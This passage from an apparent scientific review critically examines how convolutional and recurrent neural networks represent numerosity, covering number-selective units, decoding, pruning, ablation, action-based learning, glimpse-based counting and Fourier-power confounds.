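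Dots can also make the task too easy, because when every item is a plain disc on an empty background, a crude measurement such as the total amount of edge follows number closely. This isn't true of photographs, where one zebra may have more edges than five eggs. Cho and colleagues varied the colours of the dots and backgrounds in eight ways, and an untrained AlexNet still picked the larger number 79.5 to 84.7 per cent of the time. Training on photographs added only 0.9 to 6.4 percentage points.

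### What a decoder can find that a search for tuned units misses

Zhang and Wu judged the object network by its number-selective units, as Nasr and colleagues had done. A NeurIPS reviewer listed this as a weakness of Zhang and Wu's paper. A probe, or decoder, can instead read number from a whole layer, even if no single unit is number-selective.

Suppose x is the logarithm of the number of objects and s measures how textured they are. One unit's response is x + s and another's is x − s. Both responses depend on texture, so with enough images the analysis of variance rejects both units. But half the sum of the two responses is x, which a linear decoder can easily learn to compute.

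A decoder can also find too much. Number equals total area divided by average item area, so

ln(number) = ln(total area) − ln(average item area)

If number equals the difference between two quantities, and separate units track each quantity, a linear decoder could recover the number by subtracting one from the other, even if the network never combined them. Decoding is therefore more convincing when the images vary so much that adding or subtracting simple measurements does not give the number, and when the decoder also works on objects and scenes it was not trained on.

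### Number across changes of object and scene

In *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity*, Chapalain, Thirion and Eger (2024) used computer-generated photorealistic pictures of different objects in different scenes. Generating the pictures lets researchers combine any number with any object and background, whereas in real photographs certain numbers tend to occur with certain objects and backgrounds. According to Brandes and colleagues, the experiment required the network's activity to distinguish six widely spaced numbers.

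In convolutional networks trained to recognize objects, the activity across many units carried information about number even when the objects and scenes changed. Untrained networks failed to tell the numbers apart. Their activity seemed to follow summary statistics, which describe the image as a whole (its overall contrast, for example) rather than its separate objects. That would explain why untrained networks do well on dots, where such statistics predict number well. It also makes them poor models of an animal's inborn number sense, because an animal has to deal with real scenes.

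Chapalain and colleagues also examined the number-selective units. According to Brandes and colleagues, the units identified as selective with dot displays supported decoding no better than chance on the realistic pictures. Decoding from the object-trained network improved when Chapalain and colleagues left out its number-selective units. This can happen because a decoder learns from a limited set of pictures and may give weight to units whose responses vary for irrelevant reasons. The remaining units evidently held enough information to decode number. However, leaving units out of a decoder does not remove them from the network, so this result doesn't show whether the network needs them.

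In *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2023) used photographs from MS COCO, a collection with boxes marking common objects. They chose 4,000 photographs for each number of boxes from one to seven. They then recorded the responses of AlexNet's 1,000 output units, one for each category it had learned, and rescaled the responses to each picture to run from 0 to 1.

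The average response rose with the number of objects, and the responses varied less from picture to picture. An untrained AlexNet did not show this pattern when Wu and colleagues tested it on mosaics of up to seven photographs.

Because of the rescaling, the pattern might reflect the network's confidence in its classification rather than the number of objects. When a picture shows one clear object, a single unit responds far more than the others, and rescaling pushes the others towards zero. With several objects, the strongest response stands out less, so the average is higher. Wu and colleagues considered this explanation and argued against it because pictures with objects from one category gave much the same results as pictures with objects from several categories. But seven small dogs may also be harder to recognize than one large dog, so the comparison does not rule out the explanation.

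They decoded number from the 61 output units whose average response rose (48 units) or fell (13 units) with each added object from one to seven. A second network, with 2,000 intermediate units, learned to estimate the number from these 61 responses. On 1,050 new photographs, its estimates rose with the number of objects but were too high for one and two objects and too low for six and seven. When two photographs differed by three objects, the one with more objects got the higher estimate 72 per cent of the time.

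Wu and colleagues then altered the photographs to find out what the decoder was using:

- With the background blacked out, accuracy at a difference of three objects fell to 66 per cent.
- When they scrambled the photographs in a way that kept the amount of coarse and fine detail but destroyed the shapes, accuracy fell to chance at differences of up to three.
- When they replaced the objects with patches of white noise on a black background, the decoder could no longer tell the numbers apart.

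The scrambled photographs rule out a decoder that relies only on the amount of detail. The decoder's failure on noise patches is stronger evidence against the idea that it detects number itself, because a person could easily see which picture has more patches. The decoder seems to need recognizable objects, although it could also have failed because it was trained only on ordinary photographs.

The decoder still did better than chance when the objects were blacked out and the background was left in place. The background may have indicated the number of objects, since a dinner table usually holds more than an empty field. The black gaps where the objects had been could also have helped.

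Wu and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs from the same set for 600 milliseconds. Both the decoder and the 12 participants whose data they kept were better at choosing the picture with more objects when the objects closely matched AlexNet's learned categories. This fits the idea that objects must stand out from a scene before they can contribute to an estimate of their number. The human result is tentative because Wu and colleagues did not correct its significance tests for multiple comparisons.

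### Accurate networks with very few selective units

Brandes and colleagues tested both single units and whole layers, using three versions of a network with eight convolutional layers. One learned to identify the objects in a picture, the second their number, and the third both. The training pictures showed ten kinds of everyday object, such as bottles and doughnuts, on a grey background. The numbers of objects were the same 16 that Nasr and colleagues used, ranging from 1 to 30.

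In the training pictures, the objects shrank as their number rose, which kept the covered area constant, so a network could have learned to estimate number from object size. One additional test set checked for this by showing the familiar objects without shrinking them. Another showed ten new kinds of object to check whether the network depended on particular objects. The test for selective units used 16,000 images, 1,000 for each number.

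The scores in the table run from 0 to 1 and combine how many pictures of each number or object a network identified with how often its answers were right. Random guessing among 16 numbers would score about 0.06.

| | Trained on objects | Trained on number | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective units in the last layer, out of 37,632 | 147 (0.39%) | 19 (0.05%) | 71 (0.19%) |
| Preferred numerosities | Over 70% prefer 1, the rest small numbers | 28 and mainly 30 | Over 70% prefer 1, some 16 to 20 or 30 |
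| Number score, training kind of picture | – | 0.639 | 0.687 |
| Number score, average of all three kinds | – | 0.572 | 0.591 |
| Object score, average of all three kinds | 0.492 | – | 0.404 |

The network that learned only number had the fewest selective units, 19, and all of them preferred 28 or 30 objects. These units could hardly have distinguished two objects from four, yet the network was most accurate for small numbers, so other units must have carried most of the information.

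All three percentages are also below the chance rate of about 1 per cent. As in Zhang and Wu's test, this suggests that some units respond to number but also depend slightly on the kind of picture. With 16,000 images, the analysis would reject a unit about half the time even if its average responses to the three kinds of picture differed by about 2 per cent of the spread in its responses to similar pictures.

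The number score fell only slightly when the familiar objects no longer shrank as their number rose, and the difference was significant only for the number two. So the networks had not just learned to link smaller objects with larger numbers. New objects lowered the score further, mostly for numbers from 6 to 20, and decoding showed that this loss grew in the last two layers. The networks may still have used density, which would have risen with number in all three kinds of picture if the objects always spread over the same area.

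### Whether object training is enough

Brandes and colleagues also trained a decoder on each layer of each network. Decoding improved markedly towards the deeper layers in the two networks that had learned number, but it improved less and remained poor throughout in the network that had learned only objects. They concluded that learning to recognize objects is not enough to produce a representation of number. Chapalain and colleagues found the opposite.

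Brandes and colleagues suggest that a difference in task difficulty may explain the discrepancy. Chapalain and colleagues used six widely spaced numbers, while the decoders in the study by Brandes and colleagues had to distinguish 16 closely spaced numbers.

The spacing of the possible answers can greatly affect accuracy. Suppose an estimator's errors on a natural-log scale have a standard deviation of 0.25, so that it is typically wrong by about a quarter. It would be right 86 per cent of the time if it had to choose among 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, but only 36 per cent of the time with the 16 numbers from 1 to 30. It would recognize 30 much more often than 28, because it could not mistake 30 for a larger number. The networks trained on number also did better at the very top of the range.

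However, 36 per cent is nearly six times the rate expected from guessing, so spacing alone can explain poor decoding from the object network only if that network's information about number is much coarser than in this example.

The training pictures probably matter as well. Brandes and colleagues' object network was trained to distinguish only ten kinds of object, and the correct answer was "doughnut" whether a picture showed one doughnut or thirty. Discarding number would not have reduced its accuracy and might have made the task easier. Similarly, in the network trained only on number, information about object identity was present in early layers, particularly the second, but had disappeared in later ones. A network trained on varied photographs has to distinguish many more categories in less uniform scenes, and may keep information that ten categories do not require.

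However, the network trained on both tasks had a slightly higher number score than the one trained on number alone, so features that help to recognize objects may also help with number. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding the object task, because Brandes and colleagues trained the number-only network with a lower learning rate (which sets how much the weights change at each step).

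Together, the two experiments suggest that object training sometimes, but not always, produces a coarse code for number. Decoding Chapalain and colleagues' six numbers from Brandes and colleagues' object network would show how much of the conflict comes from the spacing.

### Pruning a network to the units that matter

Another way to judge number-selective units is to test whether a method that doesn't use selectivity would choose them. *Reassessing Number-Detector Units in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Truong, Noei and Karami, 2024) did this by pruning, which here means searching for the subset of units that best matches a chosen pattern. Truong's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Cognition by Pruning and Topography-Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), includes the study and gives the details.

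Truong and colleagues tested two convolutional networks, CORnet-Z and CORnet-S, whose four main layers correspond to areas of the primate visual system. Each network had an untrained version, a version trained on ImageNet photographs, and a version trained on ImageNet and then on number. The test displays held 6, 10, 17 or 29 dots, with four dot sizes and two field sizes, making 32 kinds of display. For each pair of kinds, they measured how much a layer's activity differed. They looked for a match between these differences and the distances between the numbers on a logarithmic scale.

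The pruning method left out one unit at a time and recorded how much the match worsened. It then added the units back in order of this effect, largest first, and kept the set that gave the best match. The researchers describe the target as a signature of human behaviour, but they calculated it from the logarithms of the numbers, not from people's judgements.

The table compares the units kept by pruning with those that passed an analysis of variance, for the version of CORnet-Z trained on photographs. The last column shows how many selective units would have been kept if the same number of units had been chosen at random.

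| Layer | Share of layer kept by pruning | Number-selective units | Selective units kept | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 39% | 68 | 27 | 26 |
| V2 | 35% | 44 | 26 | 15 |
| V4 | 49% | 13 | 13 | 6 |
| IT | 19% | 32 | 3 | 6 |

Truong and colleagues conclude that the two methods generally select different units and that number-selective units are not critical for the layer's representation of number. The table supports this for the last layer, IT, but in V2 and V4 pruning kept more selective units than chance would predict. In the IT layer of CORnet-S, pruning kept 66 units, none of which were among the 126 selective units. But the layer has 32,768 units, so the overlap expected by chance is only about a quarter of a unit, and finding none is very weak evidence that the methods select different units.

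The kept units also matched the target better than the selective units did in most cases. But pruning had chosen them for that match on the same displays, so a fairer comparison would have used new ones. Truong also reports that the selective units did worse than the whole layer in 8 of 22 cases. In the other 14, a small group of selective units did at least as well as tens of thousands of units together. So a layer can represent the distances between numbers without relying on selective units, but these units are still relevant to that representation.

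### A code spread over many units

Number in these networks is better described as a population code than as the work of dedicated number detectors. Brandes and colleagues' number networks were accurate with almost no number-selective units, and Chapalain and colleagues could read number more easily without such units. The 61 units that Wu and colleagues used either increased or decreased their responses as number rose, and did not need to prefer a number in the middle of the range. *Learning exact enumeration and approximate estimation in deep neural network models* (2021) describes a generative network in which such monotonic units were enough for approximate judgements, and traces the network's performance to the responses in its last hidden layer.

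A code of this kind can also be redundant, with many units carrying overlapping information. *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense* (2025) tested for redundancy in generative models by estimating number from larger and larger groups of units, starting with those most closely related to number, and describes the code as redundant. Redundancy would help explain why a decoder can be just as accurate without the number-selective units.

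Even if the code is distributed, single units that fail the selection test may still have a clear preferred numerosity. A distributed code also does not make the networks more like brains. In *Investigation of Numerosity Representation in Convolution Neural Networks*, Karami, Truong and Piazza (2025) compared population codes in networks with those in the human brain and found both shared features and key differences. According to Truong, the networks did not fully account for the number signals in scans of the parietal cortex, and they arranged the numbers differently.

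A population code can also mix number with other quantities, and we cannot tell how much from accurate decoding alone. Cho and colleagues measured this for number and the proportion of white dots. They found the main directions in which a layer's activity changed with each quantity, then calculated the smallest angle between the two sets of directions. At 90 degrees, a change in one quantity would not move the activity along the directions for the other. Training on photographs increased the angle in all 12 networks they tested. When they trained AlexNet on the same photographs with randomly shuffled labels, the angle became smaller than in the untrained network, so exposure to photographs alone was not enough to increase it.

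They then altered the trained networks' activity to make the angle up to 15 degrees larger or smaller. This had little effect on how accurately a newly trained decoder could read the two quantities. But when they erased the directions for one quantity, decoding accuracy for the other fell more if the angle was small. Two layers can therefore support equally accurate decoding of number while differing in how far their number codes depend on something else. Proportion is an easy case because it need not change when dots are added. Density usually does, so repeating the measurement with density would be a harder test of whether the code represents number itself.

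## Training networks on number and removing their number-selective units

Later layers may give a number-selective unit's response almost no weight, or use it for something unrelated to number. To test whether the network uses the unit to process number, researchers can ablate (remove) it, usually by setting its output to zero. They can also train the network to report numbers and check whether it uses the units that were selective before training.

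### What removing units can reveal

A small drop in overall accuracy after a unit is removed can hide a severe loss in one category. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing one unit lowered its accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but the loss fell unevenly across the categories. If the whole loss had fallen on one category, accuracy there would have dropped by 73 percentage points (0.2 × 365).

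Redundancy can hide a unit's role too. Suppose two units carry the same signal and the next layer uses whichever response is larger. Removing either unit changes nothing, but removing both destroys the signal. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) cites evidence that removing two units together often does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone.

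Setting a unit's output to zero isn't neutral either. If a unit prefers two dots, an output of zero is what it might give for twenty, so silencing it can mislead the next layer. Cho and colleagues avoided this when they erased whole directions in a layer's activity. They kept the average activity and removed only the variation around it, and they compared the damage with that from erasing equally many random directions. (Steering in vision-language models also works on directions in the activity and not on single units.)

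*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablation is done after training, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment that addressed this by penalizing selectivity for object classes during training. Most of the networks did as well without it, and some did better. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment for number, but Brandes and colleagues' number network was accurate with only 19 selective units, which suggests the result would be similar.

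### A network that learned to name one to nine dots

In *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023) tracked number-selective units as a network was trained on number. They adapted CORnet-S and named its four layers V1, V2, V3 and IPS, after brain areas on the route from early visual cortex to the intraparietal sulcus. Each layer is recurrent, meaning it processes its own output again before passing it on, but the network still receives the whole image at once.

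Mistry and colleagues took a network that had already learned to recognize objects in photographs and trained all of it on 36,000 images of dots to name the number in each. The images were of eight kinds, with different combinations of dot size, total area and convex hull, so that no single visual quantity rose with number in all eight.

Accuracy on new images of the same kinds was 13.1 per cent before this training, close to the 11 per cent expected from guessing. It reached 77.0 per cent after one pass through the training images and 99.6 per cent after 50. The starting accuracy is weak evidence of what the object network already represented, because its output layer had not yet learned which activity went with which number. Training only the output layer would have shown how much of the improvement required changes to earlier layers.

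The table shows what happened to the units that were number-selective before training on number. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Layer | Share of layer selective before training | Lost selectivity | Switched to another number | Kept their number | Kept their number, as a share of those still selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 27% | 66% | 19% | 14.5% | 43% |
| V2 | 29% | 56% | 27% | 17.2% | 39% |
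| V3 | 13% | 71% | 23% | 6.1% | 21% |
| IPS | 6% | 80% | 17% | 2.9% | 15% |

If training had randomly reassigned the preferred numbers of the IPS units that stayed selective, with all nine numbers equally likely, 11 per cent would have kept their old one. The observed 15 per cent is only slightly higher, so training left almost no trace of the original preferences in that layer.

Some of this apparent change may not be due to training. The IPS units' tuning curves were almost flat before training, with an average standard deviation of 9.1. With a curve that wide, a unit that prefers five would respond to one or nine at 91 per cent of its peak, so a different sample of images could easily change its preferred number. Comparing preferred numbers between two halves of the images, as Nieder and Merten did for monkey cells, would show how often they change without training.

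After training, the standard deviation was 2.47, which would reduce the response to one or nine to 27 per cent of the peak. The order of a unit's responses to the nine numbers also became much more consistent across the eight kinds of image: the average rank correlation in IPS rose from 0.34 to 0.91. This is good evidence that these units no longer depended mainly on area, dot size or convex hull. But the test used the same kinds of image as the training, and Zhang and Wu's number-trained network had done much worse when dot sizes varied more than in training.

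### Removing the survivors

Mistry and colleagues next cut the connections between the output layer and the IPS units that had kept their preferred number, about 50 of roughly 25,000. Accuracy was 99.7 per cent, so these units were not necessary. When they instead disconnected all the others, accuracy fell to 25 per cent.

This comparison is lopsided because one test removed 0.2 per cent of the layer and the other removed 99.8 per cent. Mistry and colleagues do not describe removing a random group of 50 units, and any 50 might have given similar results in both tests. An accuracy of 25 per cent is still more than twice the chance level, even though the output layer had learned to combine 25,000 units and could not adjust to having 50.

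A second version of the experiment is more convincing. It included every unit that responded to number, even if the unit also responded to the kind of image. By this looser definition, 97 per cent of IPS units were sensitive to number before training, and 13.6 per cent of those kept their preferred number after training. Removing these units, about 3,300 or 13 per cent of the layer, still did not harm performance.

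Mistry and colleagues conclude that units tuned to number before training are not "an essential foundation for numerical cognition". Their removal experiment supports only the narrower claim that the trained network can do without the units whose preferred number stayed the same. By the looser definition, 86 per cent of the number-sensitive IPS units changed their preferred number and almost none lost their sensitivity, so training may have built on these units by retuning them. A better test of whether they are a foundation would be to remove them before training and check whether the network learns more slowly.

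*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing units selective for object classes does more damage early in training than later. Mistry and colleagues likewise found that their surviving units became less important as training went on.

### The shape of the code after training

When the network was almost always right, about 86 per cent of IPS units still responded to both number and the kind of image. The tuning of individual units also kept changing after accuracy had levelled off. At a given stage, more than half of each layer's selective units had a preference that they did not have originally and would lose by the end. The arrangement of the numbers in the joint activity of the IPS layer was steadier. Over the first ten passes, an IPS unit's ranking of the numbers changed by an average of 0.10 from one pass to the next (one minus the rank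 correlation), compared with 0.02 for the layer's arrangement.

Mistry and colleagues mapped the nine numbers by the similarity of their activity patterns, as Karami and colleagues did with brain scans. Before training, the numbers were bunched together. Afterwards, those in IPS formed an arch. Position along one dimension rose with number, and position along the other depended on the distance from five, the middle of the range. With training, the spacing along the first dimension went from roughly logarithmic to nearly even.

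Mistry and colleagues compare this with children's development. Young children tend to place numbers on a line at logarithmic intervals, while older children tend to space them more evenly and use the midpoint as a reference. However, the task alone could explain the network's even spacing. A network that must name exact numbers is penalized as much for confusing eight with nine as for confusing one with two, so it benefits from separating both pairs equally well.

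The midpoint may also be a product of the mapping. Suppose the difference between two activity patterns grows with the gap between the numbers but levels off at a gap of about four. The number one would then be as far from five as from nine, which is impossible on a straight line, so the line must bend. If the differences depend only on the size of the gap, the bend is symmetrical about the middle of the range. Five would then look like a reference point even though no unit measured distance from it. Mistry and colleagues checked that no other number works as the reference, but both explanations predict that result.

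### Units that prefer an empty display

Nasr and Nieder removed units for a different purpose in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*. In their network trained on photographs, about 790 of the 3,939 number-selective units preferred an empty display. The average response of these units fell gradually as the number of dots increased. They take this as a sign that the units represent zero as the smallest number on a scale and not merely as the absence of a picture.

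A unit that responds to blank background could behave the same way, because each dot interrupts the background. One control set kept total dot area constant, which should expose a unit that measures the amount of background. It would not expose a unit that responds to how many parts of the image are empty, because more dots still occupy more places. Recognizing an empty display is also easier than judging a number, since it only requires detecting whether anything is there.

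To test whether the units were useful, Nasr and Nieder trained a support vector machine to identify the number of dots, from zero to four, using only the activity of the selective units. It was right on 84.6 per cent of new images, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The images all came from trials that another classifier had got right in a matching task, so they may have been easier than average.

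They then silenced the units that preferred zero, by setting their activity to zero, and tested the classifier without retraining it. It became significantly worse at recognizing an empty display. Silencing just as many units that preferred other numbers didn't affect its recognition of empty displays but made it worse at identifying one to four dots. Silencing all the units that preferred a particular number of dots likewise impaired its recognition of that number.

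The control with equally many units rules out general damage as the explanation. But the researchers had chosen units that responded most to an empty display. Silencing them removed the strongest part of the classifier's input for that display and probably made the input resemble that for a display with dots. One would expect almost any classifier trained on these units to show a specific loss. The result also doesn't show that the object network used the units, since naming photographs never required it to report zero.

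### How both removal results can hold

Mistry and colleagues found that removing number-selective units did not impair performance, whereas Nasr and Nieder found that it caused a specific impairment. The experiments differ in which units they removed and what remained for the read-out to use.

| | Mistry and colleagues | Nasr and Nieder |
|---|---|---|
| Training on number | The whole network | Only a separate classifier |
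| Units removed | Those that kept their original preferred number | Those that preferred zero |
| Share of the read-out's input removed | 0.2%, or about 13% by the looser definition | 20% |
| What remained | Most of the layer, including units tuned during training | Only selective units that preferred other numbers |
| Control with equally many other units | None described | Yes |
| Effect | No loss of accuracy | Worse recognition of zero |

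Mistry and colleagues' output layer received input from all of the IPS units and was trained together with them. Most of the units that remained after the removal carried information about number, so many could substitute for the removed ones. Nasr and Nieder's classifier received input only from units that had passed the selectivity test, so silencing one preference group left it with no units that responded most to that group's number.

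Swapping the two designs would show how much this explains the difference. Researchers could train Nasr and Nieder's classifier on all 37,632 units in the layer, then remove the units that prefer zero. They could also take Mistry and colleagues' trained network, remove every unit that prefers four after training, regardless of how that preference arose, and test whether performance drops specifically for four. Neither published experiment shows that a network trained only on objects relies on number-selective units to recognize objects.

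### Learning number from actions

A network can also learn about number without being given a number as the correct answer. Cho and colleagues found that networks separated number from the proportion of white dots better after training without category labels. Training on computer-generated patterns instead of photographs also worked, and the patterns with the richest structure did better than unlabeled photographs.

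Kondapaneni and Perona (2024), in *A number sense as an emergent property of the manipulating brain*, modeled their training task on a child playing with small objects and a bowl. The child can put an object in, take one out or shake the bowl to move the objects around. The network receives pictures from before and after an action and has to identify which of the three it was. Two identical copies of an image network each convert one picture into a pair of coordinates, and a small classifier compares the two pairs.

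The network trained on 162,000 pairs of pictures with no more than three objects in each. In the harder version, the objects were squares that varied in side length from 10 to 30 pixels and in contrast from about 10 to 100 per cent, so overall brightness was a poor guide to number. After training, the network misclassified fewer than 1 per cent of actions with up to three objects, but made more errors as the number rose above three.

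The coordinates extended much further, with pictures of up to 30 objects lying along a line almost perfectly in order of number. Pictures of zero to about six objects formed a separate cluster for each number, which an algorithm found without labels, while those of larger numbers overlapped. Kondapaneni and Perona used the distance between the clusters for zero and one as a unit to estimate the number of objects from a picture's position along the line. The estimates were accurate to within 10 to 15 per cent and slightly too low for larger numbers, as people's estimates are.

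The training task helps explain the order. "Put" raises the number of objects by one, "take" lowers it by one and "shake" leaves it unchanged. Since the objects could also move during every action, a change in number was the most reliable way to tell the actions apart. The extrapolation from three objects to 30 is the stronger result, because nothing in the training required it. It would follow if each additional object moved the coordinates by a similar amount, as in the summation units of older models. Kondapaneni and Perona say their model predicts such units.

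It is less certain what the network adds up. The objects were scattered over an image of fixed size, so density rose in proportion to number. Every object was a square, so the number of corners was always four times the number of objects. Kondapaneni and Perona looked for other image properties that could explain the estimates and found no convincing candidate, though they say the question deserves more attention. Using other shapes, or confining the objects to part of the image, would make a stricter test.

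### Visiting objects one at a time

Some networks receive a scene one piece at a time, which makes something closer to counting possible. In *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi, 2026), a robot arm moved to each of up to ten objects in turn while a camera on its wrist took a picture at each step. A recurrent network kept an internal state from step to step and learned to output the count and predict the arm's next position. With a tenth of the training data, it was right 96.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 61 per cent for networks that used only images.

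The network still reached 96.6 per cent accuracy when Shangguan and colleagues shuffled the arm positions it had to predict, so that they no longer matched the images. They conclude that having to predict movement helps the network learn even if the movements carry no useful information. But the recurrent network could have kept track of the number of steps, which was higher for larger counts. The image-only network that received the whole sequence averaged its frames, which discards that number.

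Its internal activity fits that explanation. As the sequence progressed, the activity moved around a circle, and its final angle increased by about 31 degrees for each additional object. Such a network might be counting the robot's stops rather than the objects. Adding stops at empty places would test this.

Thompson, Sheahan and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot counting with a dual-stream neural network model*, removed this shortcut by giving their network the same number of glimpses for every image. The images held one to five copies of a letter on an invisible grid of 36 places. In a harder task, there were also up to two copies of the letter A, which the network had to ignore. The network works as follows:

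1. A fixed rule chooses 12 points to look at, all near letters, and makes sure that every letter gets at least one glimpse.
2. At each point, the network receives a distorted copy of the image in which the centre is enlarged and the surroundings are compressed, much as in human vision.
3. One stream processes what the glimpse contains, and another processes the coordinates of the point.
4. A recurrent layer combines the two streams and updates its internal state after each glimpse.
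5. A layer of 36 units, one for each place on the grid, marks where there are letters to count.
6. The output layer converts this map into an answer from one to five.

The network needs both streams because it often looks at the same letter more than once. Three similar glimpses could come from three letters or from one letter seen three times, and the coordinates help distinguish these cases. When a glimpse falls between two letters, its contents help show how many letters are there. Marking the same place on the map twice does not add to the total, so repeated glimpses need not cause overcounting.

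Thompson and colleagues trained the network on the letters B, C, D and E and tested it on F, G, H and J at new brightness levels. The table gives the network's accuracy on these unfamiliar images, where guessing would give 20 per cent.

| | Letters only | With As to ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stream network | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| Without glimpse positions | 48.0% | 52.7% |
| Without glimpse contents | 80.4% | 42.1% |
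| Positions in the wrong order | 79.4% | 87.6% |
| Without training on the map | 85.3% | 93.9% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 63.0% | 25.5% |
| Convolutional network with training on the map | 90.7% | 33.6% |

The convolutional network scored 99.9 per cent on new images of the kind it was trained on, so it had learned something that did not carry over to new letters. The versions without positions or contents lacked that input during training as well as testing, so their results show what a network can learn without it, whereas removing units from a trained network shows only what it has come to depend on.

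With letters only, the two-stream network was right 80.4 per cent of the time without seeing the image. The rule for choosing glimpses places them around the letters, so much of the answer can be inferred from the 12 points alone. Part of the success with unfamiliar letters therefore comes from a rule that has already located every object, whereas an animal or a network facing a real scene would have to find the objects itself.

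For the harder task, the stream for contents also learned to distinguish the As from the other letters before learning to count. This earlier training used examples of all the letters and brightness levels, including those reserved for the test. Without it, accuracy on the unfamiliar images was 42.9 per cent. The test with letters only is better evidence that the network can count unfamiliar objects, because it did not use this earlier training.

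Neither task separates number from density. All the letters were the same size and lay on the same grid, so the density of the letters to be counted always rose with their number.

### How close this comes to counting

Thompson and colleagues' network gathers information about the objects over time and combines glimpses in a way that can prevent it from counting the same object twice. One-by-one counting has both of these features, which a single feedforward pass lacks. The responses of some units in the network's recurrent layer also increase or decrease progressively as glimpses accumulate, like those of cells in the monkey parietal cortex.

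But the network's method is best described as serial inspection followed by a sum. It need not assign "one" to the first letter, "two" to the next and so on, because it can mark the places that contain letters and derive the number from the finished map. That last step would resemble the summation in Dehaene and Changeux's model. The network also takes 12 glimpses whether there is one letter or five, while people need more time for each extra item when they count.

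A test with 24 people gave partial support to this account. They counted three to six letters, either moving their eyes freely or looking only at the centre of the screen. Looking only at the centre lowered their accuracy by 16.6 percentage points when there were As to ignore, and by a non-significant 3.3 points when there were none. The network showed the same pattern only if it still received the locations of the planned glimpses while its simulated gaze stayed in the centre. Thompson and colleagues interpret these signals as shifts of attention without eye movements, an additional assumption that the experiment did not test directly.

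They do not present the network as a model of subitizing or of estimating tens or hundreds of items. Unlike counting, the network also has a fixed range. The map has room for a sixth letter, but the output layer has only five possible answers, so the network could not report six without a new output and more training.

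## Number or density: image statistics and tests from human perception

In many of these experiments, some other property of the image still rose with number, as density did in Thompson and colleagues' letter displays and Kondapaneni and Perona's images of squares. A network could then do well by responding to that property instead of number, if the property is simple to measure and correlates closely enough with number.

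### A measurement that rises in both displays

Total contour length is an easy case. If N equal dots have a total area of A, each has a radius of √(A/πN), and the sum of their outlines is

contour length = N × 2π × √(A/πN) = 2√(πAN)

Total contour length grows with the square root of the number of dots even when total dot area is fixed. The table compares two of the displays that Nasr and colleagues used, one with a dot radius of 7 pixels and the other with a total dot area of 1,200 pixels.

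| Number of dots | 1 | 6 | 14 | 24 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contour length, fixed radius (pixels) | 44 | 264 | 616 | 1,056 | 1,319 |
| Contour length, fixed total area (pixels) | 123 | 301 | 459 | 602 | 673 |

A unit whose response increased with contour length would respond more to larger numbers in both displays, though at different rates. A unit tuned to a contour length of about 300 pixels would prefer six dots in both, so it could seem to be tuned to number. A unit tuned to 600 pixels would prefer 14 dots in one display and 24 in the other, so comparing its preferred numbers would show that it was not tuned to number.

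### Fourier power

Another statistic barely changes between such displays. A computer can rebuild any greyscale picture by adding up striped patterns whose brightness varies in smooth waves. Each pattern has an orientation, a spatial frequency (the number of stripes per unit of distance), a strength, and a phase (the position of its stripes). The Fourier transform calculates the strengths and phases. Broad stripes capture large shapes, and fine stripes capture edges and detail.

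Paul, van Ackooij and colleagues (2022), in *Numerosity tuning in human association cortices and local image contrast representations*, added up these strengths over all orientations, and over all frequencies up to a limit set by the size of the dots. They call the total "aggregate Fourier power". (Power often means the square of the strength, but a sum of squares would simply measure total dot area.) With contrast fixed and the power of one dot set to 1, the total for N dots was approximately

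P = N^0.47

That gives 1.9 for four dots and 3.7 for sixteen. Dot size made almost no difference. Doubling a dot's diameter makes its broadest stripes four times as strong but confines them to a quarter of the range of frequencies and orientations, so the sum stays the same. Spacing mainly affects phase, which the sum does not include. The exponent is close to a half because the stripes from randomly placed dots partly cancel, so their combined strength grows with about the square root of the number of dots.

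Paul and colleagues scanned five people as they viewed displays of one to seven dots, or 20. The displays held total area, dot size or contour length constant, or packed the dots closely together. In the early visual areas V1 to V3, activity rose steadily with number in the parts that represent the centre of gaze, where the dots appeared. Fourier power predicted this activity better than number did, and number predicted it better than models based on luminance, edges and several other quantities. In later areas, number predicted tuned responses better than Fourier power did.

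The margins were small, about half a percentage point of the variation in early areas and one point in later ones. In these displays, number almost completely determines Fourier power. The Fourier model would fit nearly as well even if early visual areas did no Fourier analysis and responded to number raised to the power of 0.47. It was compared with a model that used the logarithm of number, so the difference in fit may reflect the shape of the response curve more than what the cells measure.

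The same problem affects Paul and colleagues' evidence on networks. They took 16 published curves of monotonic responses, half from Stoianov and Zorzi's network and half from the KAIST team's untrained AlexNet. The curves followed Fourier power more closely than the logarithm of number, but a quadratic function of number fitted them about as well as Fourier power did. They did not run either network, so they could not check whether its responses changed when Fourier power changed but number stayed the same.

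### From Fourier power to a preferred number

Paul and colleagues point out that rising inputs alone may be enough to produce tuned responses, if some excite a cell and others inhibit it. For example, suppose excitation starts when P exceeds 1 and inhibition, twice as steep, starts when P exceeds 2:

output = max(0, max(0, P − 1) − 2 × max(0, P − 2))

The output is 0 for one dot, 0.4 for two, 0.9 for four, 0.3 for eight and 0 for sixteen. This unit seems to respond most strongly to four dots, and it would do so whatever their size.

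Varying the contrast would show whether a unit responds to Fourier power instead of number. Fourier power doubles when the contrast between the dots and the background doubles, so a unit that responds to Fourier power and preferred four dots would then prefer one. People's estimates of number hardly change with contrast until the dots become difficult to see. Paul and colleagues suggest that a visual system could correct for contrast by dividing Fourier power by the average contrast of the items.

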